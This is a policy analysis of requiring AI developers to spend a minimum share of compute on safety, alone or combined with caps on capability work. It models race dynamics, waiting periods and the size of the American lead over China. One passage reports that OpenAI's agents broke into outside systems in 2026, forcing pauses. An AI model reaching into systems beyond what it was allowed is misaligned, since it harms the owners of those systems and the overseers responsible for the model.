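Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when companies could slow down without a law. By Gan's account, two companies choose how fast to advance toward a safety threshold that keeps rising, and either could cause a disaster for both. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A floor that made AI development somewhat safer might therefore weaken the shared fear that could otherwise lead companies to slow down. A slowdown is also harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities. A floor's audits would help only a little, because they measure how much a developer spends,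 not what its best model can do.

The models agree that a reward for arriving first leads to more speed or less safety than the developers would jointly choose. They are less consistent about how the number of developers matters. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In Gan's base case, the effect is dramatic:

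| Developers | Capability work | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

By this estimate, a floor could slow the race more by discouraging entry than by requiring safety work. In the earlier entry calculation, a one-third floor reduced the number of developers the market could support from five to four. That would change nothing here, because four developers race as hard as five, but a drop to three would add over three months and lower the risk by 6 points.

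This is a poor reason to favor a floor. The base case assumes that a fourth developer adds no danger at a given pace, so each developer's share of the total shrinks as others join. If each developer does add danger, competition for the prize is strongest with three developers, and with more, each can end up doing less capability work. Total risk still rises with every developer from one to five. Fewer developers are safer under both assumptions, but only the base case supports the large differences in pace.

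### Safety work that also speeds capability

A safety floor could speed up AI development if safety research makes models more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly to get AI systems to do what people want. It later became a standard step in turning language models into useful chatbots.

Whether the floor slows a developer depends on how the developer funds the extra safety work. Suppose a quarter of safety research also advances capability, and a developer raises its safety work from 5 units to 25 by charging its customers more. Its effective capability work grows from 51.25 units to 56.25, and it finishes about half a month sooner than it would without the law. If it funds the safety work by cutting capability work, the floor still slows it down, as in the earlier calculation.

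Spillover weakens a rule more when the rule leaves little compute for capability work. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability work. It assumed that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. By Gan's formula, 18 months would stretch to 33 with only the direct 5 percent. Spillover doubles the effective compute for capability work and reduces the 33 months to 28, canceling a third of the delay.

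To discourage developers from using safety compute for capability work, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring them to publish the code and results of the required safety research, with a few exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's design. A developer that used the compute for capability work would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mostly need to check that the work was public, which is easier than judging whether it was about safety.

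Publishing findings changes the reward for speed, which a spending floor alone does not. Gan shows that if every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would jointly choose. The proposal applies this idea only to the safety budget, so developers would continue the main race with the compute that stays private. In practice, publication would also be delayed, which would give the discoverer some head start, and it would inform rivals abroad.

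Too much openness could make the safety research worse. Developers might exclude their newest models and methods to avoid revealing them, and those models most need study. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capability work, and raise the minimum as the publication rules improved.

A stricter definition of safety work is the other obvious remedy. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability work than leave useful capability work uncounted. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they want to leave room for safety research and serving customers.

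Their approach suits a limit on capability work better than a safety floor. A developer that doesn't get credit for a safety project can still meet a limit by serving more customers, but to meet a floor it has to find another project that counts.

### Pairing the floor with a limit on capability work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that safety spending alone will not be enough. He writes that Anthropic had always put a substantial part of its efforts into studying and addressing risks, but that capabilities had begun to advance so fast that developers also had to slow them down. A government could require both by combining a safety floor with a limit on capability work.

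The next table applies Gan's formulas to a 25 percent safety share, a limit that delays the finish by 12 months, and the two together.

| Rule for every developer | Capability work | Safety work | Customers | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 months | 75% |
| Floor only, customers pay | 50% | 25% | 25% | 18 months | 46% |
| Limit only | 7.7% | 5% | 87.3% | 30 months | 47% |
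| Floor and limit | 7.7% | 25% | 67.3% | 30 months | 16% |

The two rules together do much better than either alone because the extra months are worth more when developers do more safety research in them. The limit also stops developers from taking compute from customers to go faster. Customers get more compute than before, though they wait a year longer for the best models.

That wait causes large losses for customers. Under the 11.5 percent cap on those losses described earlier, adding cuts in capability work to a well-timed safety program lowers the risk by at most one more point, according to Gan. Only a government willing to accept a long delay can get the large gain in the last row.

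The benefit also depends on safety research being productive. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates that if safety research achieved nothing, the year's delay would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because developers would spend longer with dangerous models without learning how to make them safer. A floor that customers paid for would leave the risk unchanged in that case. Under ten different assumptions about how safety research might work, the two minimums together lowered the risk by between 15 and 71 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

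Dean and Larsen propose capping capability work at 15 percent of compute, with no safety floor, and letting developers decide what to do with the rest. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. Gan's formula gives a delay of 7.4 months for a developer that cuts capability work from 50 percent of compute to 15 percent. Some of the difference may arise because Gan's period begins only when AI can already automate machine learning engineering, while a cap from January 2027 could start to have an effect before then.

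A cap can raise the safety share without requiring it. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a developer cuts capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent and expands its other uses in proportion. Research that doesn't advance capability rises from 4 percent to 11 percent of compute, or 37 percent of all research compute. The developer would then meet a floor of one-third of research compute, mostly because it did less capability work. The cap doesn't guarantee this, however, because a developer could use all the freed compute to serve customers.

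The case for limiting compute rests on how much research depends on it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress varies with research compute to the power of 0.45, close to Gan's assumed one half. Using 0.45 in Gan's formula would shorten the delay from the 7.7 percent limit from 12 months to 11. After accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli also estimates that AI's own contribution explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR had put that contribution at 80 percent. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute should work better than METR's figure suggests.

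A limit on capability work has to cover every developer. In Gan's model, three developers acting jointly would each choose a capability share of 0.06 percent. If only one adopted that share, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three adopted it.

### How the proposals' authors see them

The people who propose these rules are quite doubtful about them. The AI Futures Project wrote its August proposals in less than a week and said none was as polished as its longer plan for an international agreement. Dean and Larsen say they are "not very confident in any given detail." They expect a year's delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up something more durable.

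The AI Futures Project also objects that any constant share adds most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when time is worth less than it is near the end, as the danger grows and AI can help with safety research. Gan's formulas support this objection. Under the 7.7 percent limit, developers take 11 months longer than at full speed to reach the halfway point in capability, but only about one month longer to complete the second half. Gan assumes that, at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half. A safety floor has the same weakness if developers fund it by cutting capability work.

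A waiting period would put more of the delay near the end. Amodei proposed in late November 2026 that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would delay it by about 4 weeks if continued. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar result with the AI Futures Project's model and consider it far short of the one or two years that Amodei hopes to gain. During the wait, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

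elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps on research compute as about as good as such waits or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, with the cap slowing development at once and the wait having more effect later.

Capping the amount of research compute instead of its share would also put more of the delay near the end. The post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, recommends such a hard cap, with a progressive tax on research compute below it. A developer held to a share can regain speed by buying more chips, which a fixed amount would prevent. Gan mentions this risk for every rule based on shares.

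Under Gan's formula, freezing capability compute at its starting amount would stretch the 18 months to almost 32. The second half of the capability gains would take 7.6 months instead of 2.9. But if total compute kept doubling every six months, capability work would use just over 1 percent of a developer's chips by the end of that period, and the developer could speed up greatly as soon as anyone lifted the cap.

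## Whether the rule changes who leads

A safety floor can change which developers lead if it delays some more than others. Developers start with different safety shares and different access to money, and foreign developers may face no floor. Within one country, a one-third floor mostly removes an advantage that less careful developers have over more careful ones. Between countries, the outcome depends on how the delay compares with the current lead and how much the countries behind rely on copying the leader.

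### A careful lab and its rival

Suppose two labs each have a research budget of 100 units. One spends 15 percent on safety and the other 3 percent. The careful lab then has 85 units left for capability work, or 88 percent of its rival's 97.

By Gan's formula for the pace of research, the careful lab needs 18.7 months for work that takes its rival 18. This three-week delay is small, but it grows with the safety share. If the careful lab alone raised its share to one third, it would have 69 percent of its rival's capability spending and finish 2.2 months after its rival. Managers who think a third is the right share may stay at 15 percent because they expect the rival to spend a smaller share.

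With a one-third floor and fixed budgets, both labs have 66.7 units for capability work. The careful lab cuts its capability work by 22 percent and the rival by 31 percent. The rival keeps whatever it built before the law, but that head start shrinks as compute grows. If research compute doubles every six months, the careful lab's cumulative capability compute will be 96 percent of its rival's after a year.

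The floor protects careful developers only up to the required share. With a 10 percent floor, the rival's capability spending would drop to 90 units, still more than the careful lab's 85. With a one-third floor, a lab that spent half its budget on safety would have only 75 percent of the capability spending of a rival that had the same budget and spent the minimum on safety.

### When the rival keeps its advantage

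The labs end up level only because their budgets are equal and fixed, and because both report their safety work honestly.

| Case | Careful lab's capability work | Rival's capability work | Careful lab relative to rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 85.0 | 97.0 | 88% |
| One-third floor, fixed budgets | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100% |
| Floor, both raise money to keep their capability work | 85.0 | 97.0 | 88% |
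| Floor, only the rival raises money | 66.7 | 97.0 | 69% |
| Floor, rival relabels 10 units | 66.7 | 76.7 | 87% |

The rival would have to increase its research budget by 45 percent to keep all its capability work, but an increase of 14 percent would restore the old gap if the careful lab couldn't raise more money too. A safety spending floor could therefore hurt a careful lab with poor access to capital by replacing a small disadvantage with a larger one.

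If both labs respond to higher costs with the same elasticity e, the careful lab does (97/85)^(e − 1) times as much capability work as its rival under the floor. That is 94 percent as much at an elasticity of 0.5 and 14 percent more at an elasticity of 2. The careful lab can overtake its rival because it already spends 15 percent of its budget on safety, so the floor raises its cost of a dollar of capability work by 27.5 percent, compared with 45.5 percent for the rival.

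A rival can restore the original ranking more cheaply by relabelling capability work as safety work than by raising more money. If it reports just under a tenth of its budget as safety work while using it for capabilities, the careful lab returns to its original rank, with a fifth less capability work of its own. An honest lab might reasonably prefer no spending floor to one with weak audits.

Better research methods matter too. In Gan's formula, a lab that gets 7 percent more progress from the same compute makes up the whole difference between 85 and 97 units. A modest discovery known to only one lab could therefore decide which lab leads, with or without a floor.

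Some people doubt that careful labs need protection. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former lead official on AI, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous. According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), he said that giving up some performance for reliability is good business. In the example, he would be right if the careful lab's reputation brought it a budget 14 percent larger than its rival's.

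Dario Amodei relies partly on the same mechanism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But he also writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, so its reputation doesn't seem to have made up for everything it lost by being careful.

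### How far ahead American models are

Estimates of the American lead over China range from about three to nine months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the low estimate, measuring the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the benchmark score of the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 93 days on 3 December 2026, up from 64 days when Kimi's weights were released a month earlier. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until the next open release, so the estimate depends on when it is made.

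The gap is longer by other measures. A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level that an OpenAI model had first passed on 23 April. That October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), says American frontier labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months.

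| Measure | Lag | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, Raschka | 3 months | Unreleased models, closed Chinese models |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6 months | Unreleased models, skills that benchmarks miss |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | 6–7 months | All other skills, unreleased models |

Unreleased models could change the estimated gap most. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. If American labs typically use a model internally for two months before selling it, and Chinese labs release theirs at once, a three-month public gap is a real gap of five months. If Chinese labs hold models back for longer than American labs do, the real gap is smaller than the public one. The labs' internal models are also the ones that matter in a race where AI helps build its successors.

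Open and closed models may also be improving at different speeds. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models could handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the length of tasks they could handle doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If those trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR's November estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months, shorter than Mozilla's figure for open models. If that estimate holds for the leading closed models, open models are no longer gaining on them.

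The 1.8 months that a one-third floor adds to an 18-month period is a large part of a three-month lead (60 percent) but a minor part of a seven-month lead (about a quarter). Even the longest delay in the earlier calculation, 2.7 months, is slightly shorter than Raschka's 93 days.

The United States already trails China in open-weight models. Raschka finds that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, almost twice as long as China's Kimi.

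The length of a lead in months is also a poor measure of what the leader can do with it. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a gap matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, as when one country can attack computer systems that the other can't defend. The cybersecurity measure is more informative about that than the general indexes are.

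### The gap in compute

The United States has a much larger lead over China in computing power than in models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the ratio of computing power at about nine to one. Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. The gap is wider between two individual sites. By Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

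Part of the gap comes from how powerful each chip is. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, said that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. That comparison leaves out how many chips each side has. The comparison of two sites leaves out every other site, and a count of chips in China leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

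Parrack uses the compute ratio to argue that the United States has room to slow down. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Gan's assumption that pace rises with the square root of compute gives the same figure. An American lab could then match its rival's speed with a fraction of its own compute and use much of the rest for safety and security.

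The advantage also applies to the use of AI. If the two countries' models were about equally good, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers in its economy and military as China. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for other uses. This assumes that all American research combined uses only as much compute as China's. If three American labs each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15.

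How developers pay for a floor affects this second advantage. In the earlier example, a developer that protected its capability work cut its customers' compute from 45 units to 25. If every American developer did the same and Chinese developers changed nothing, a ninefold lead in AI available to customers would shrink to fivefold. American models would still come out as early as before, but fewer copies would be running.

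Parrack also considers what happens if China pools its compute and the United States can't. If five American labs split all American compute equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's, but would do research only 1.3 times as fast. Chinese pooling would therefore greatly weaken the argument but not quite reverse it.

If a leading lab does research 1.9 times as fast as its follower, as Parrack estimates, its lead should grow by more than five months every year, but the lag between public releases has not grown that way. Among the open-weight releases that Raschka lists, Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind the closed frontier in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in 2026. Either the compute advantage is too recent to show up in these lags, or the followers get much of their progress from the leaders.

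### How much of China's progress depends on America's

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed, which they say the usual measure of the lead doesn't answer. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). They pay most attention to distillation because it may have a large effect and is comparatively easy to reduce.

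The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. It estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

Those two estimates imply that about half of China's current speed depends on American progress, since China would need 12 months without that progress to cover a lead of about six months. Any American delay would then delay China by about half as long, so a 1.8-month delay would shrink the American lead by about 0.9 months. The next table compares this with a case in which China doesn't depend on American progress, and with a much stricter rule that delays American developers by a year.

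| American lead now | After a one-third floor, if China is unaffected | After a one-third floor, if half the delay passes on | After a 12-month delay, if half of it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 months | 2.1 months | China ahead |
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 5.1 months | none |
| 9 months | 7.2 months | 8.1 months | 3.0 months |

With a one-third floor alone, the United States keeps its lead in every row, while the year's delay eliminates a typical lead. The calculation is crude because it assumes that China's dependence stays the same as its models catch up with the American ones, even though a smaller gap leaves less to copy.

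If distillation and theft stopped, an American delay would do little to slow China, but the United States would need that protection less because its lead would grow every month. Assuming China's homegrown progress is half as fast as American progress, an American developer would gain about six months of lead in a year, far more than it would lose to the spending floor.

National rank could therefore depend more on whether security counts as safety work than on the size of the required share. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can obtain the models or the algorithms behind them overnight, and cites a 2024 report by the research organization RAND on how poorly labs are defended against a state. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that slowing capability work while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when AI surpasses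 people. A spending requirement that paid for better security would help widen that lead, but it might draw staff away from security if that work didn't count.

Parrack also doubts that a developer that moves faster always finishes sooner. He points to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, after its agents had broken into outside systems. If the extra safety work prevented a single two-month pause, it would offset the 1.8-month delay caused by the floor, but the required spending doesn't guarantee that it would prevent one.

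### Amodei's limit and the case against slowing

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without giving up the American lead. But Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. Amodei believes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" because China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, and because its developers might take fewer precautions.

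Amodei wants more time than the lead he is willing to give up, which is three to nine months by the estimates above. He would close the gap partly by slowing China. His essay asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The November essay takes the same position. Amodei rejects a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but still wants to slow down.

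In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks Amodei asks for too little. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the US lead allows, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

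Opponents of any slowdown think the lead is too valuable to give up. President Trump said in September that he was against slowing down because whoever wins AI wins. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a *Washington Post* column, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons maker Anduril, on why this race differs from the nuclear one. Brose argues that a country that fell behind in missiles could build more of them, but one that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because the leader uses its better AI to improve the next generation faster.

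This argument applies fully to a freeze, which Thiessen opposes, but it is weaker against a safety floor. If better AI speeds up its own improvement, the leading country benefits first, and a floor keeps the United States ahead as long as the delay it causes is shorter than the country's lead. The danger is greatest if the true lead is near the bottom of the range and China passes the United States just before this feedback becomes strong. Someone who accepts the three-month figure and believes a lost lead is permanent has good reason to object to even a two-month delay.

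The disagreement is therefore partly about facts. Those who think the United States can slow down without losing its lead measure that lead in compute, expect China to slow when it has less to copy, and believe the United States could speed up again in time. The AI Futures Project makes the last point explicitly. If the government lifted the floor, a developer that had spent 6 percent on safety before the law could immediately raise its capability compute by 41 percent, which would increase its pace by about 19 percent, but it would not recover the months already lost.

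Amodei and Bauschard also disagree about what a large lead would do. Amodei treats it as protection, while Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American development before it was too late. If the report is right, a smaller lead would reduce that risk, and losing a month or two of it would do little harm.

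### If China adopted a share too

The Oxford statement that repeated the one-third figure had two Chinese conveners, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, so the idea already has support among prominent Chinese scientists. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American rule because China also wants AI development to be safe. The effect on who leads would depend on the share China chose and how its developers paid for it.

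Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Suppose that both labs now spend 6 percent of their research compute on safety, the share Anthropic reported, and that the square-root rule holds.

| Safety floors | American lab's capability compute relative to Chinese lab's | Relative research speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| One third in the United States only | 2.5 | 1.6 |
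| One third in the United States, 10% in China | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| One third in both, fixed budgets | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| One third in both, only the American lab can add compute | 4.9 | 2.2 |

A Chinese floor of 10 percent would have symbolic value but would barely change the race, because it would reduce the Chinese lab's capability work by only 4 percent. If both labs faced a floor of one third and neither could expand, the ratio of their capability work would stay the same. But an American lab with willing investors could buy more compute and maintain its capability work, while a Chinese lab short of advanced chips would have to cut its own, so the common floor would widen the American lead.

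Chinese officials could object to a common share for that reason. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to restrict trade to bring China to a deal that binds both sides. Requiring a higher percentage from developers with more chips might be easier for China to accept, but it would deliberately reduce the American lead.

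Judging by the reaction to Amodei's September essay, Beijing might object to a proposal that came with chip controls. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI technology. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back with restrictions on chips and models. Both complaints are about containment, not about spending more on safety. A common spending floor without chip controls would avoid them, but it would also remove the measure Amodei relies on to protect the lead.

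Each government would also have to trust the other's figures. Amodei insists on strict verification of any agreement with China, since a country that slowed down because it believed a false promise could lose its lead. Labs in either country could cheat on a safety share by relabelling other work as safety, without hiding any chips. Inspectors would therefore need to see what the chips were running, and each country would have to admit inspectors from the other country or a neutral body to its most valuable laboratories.
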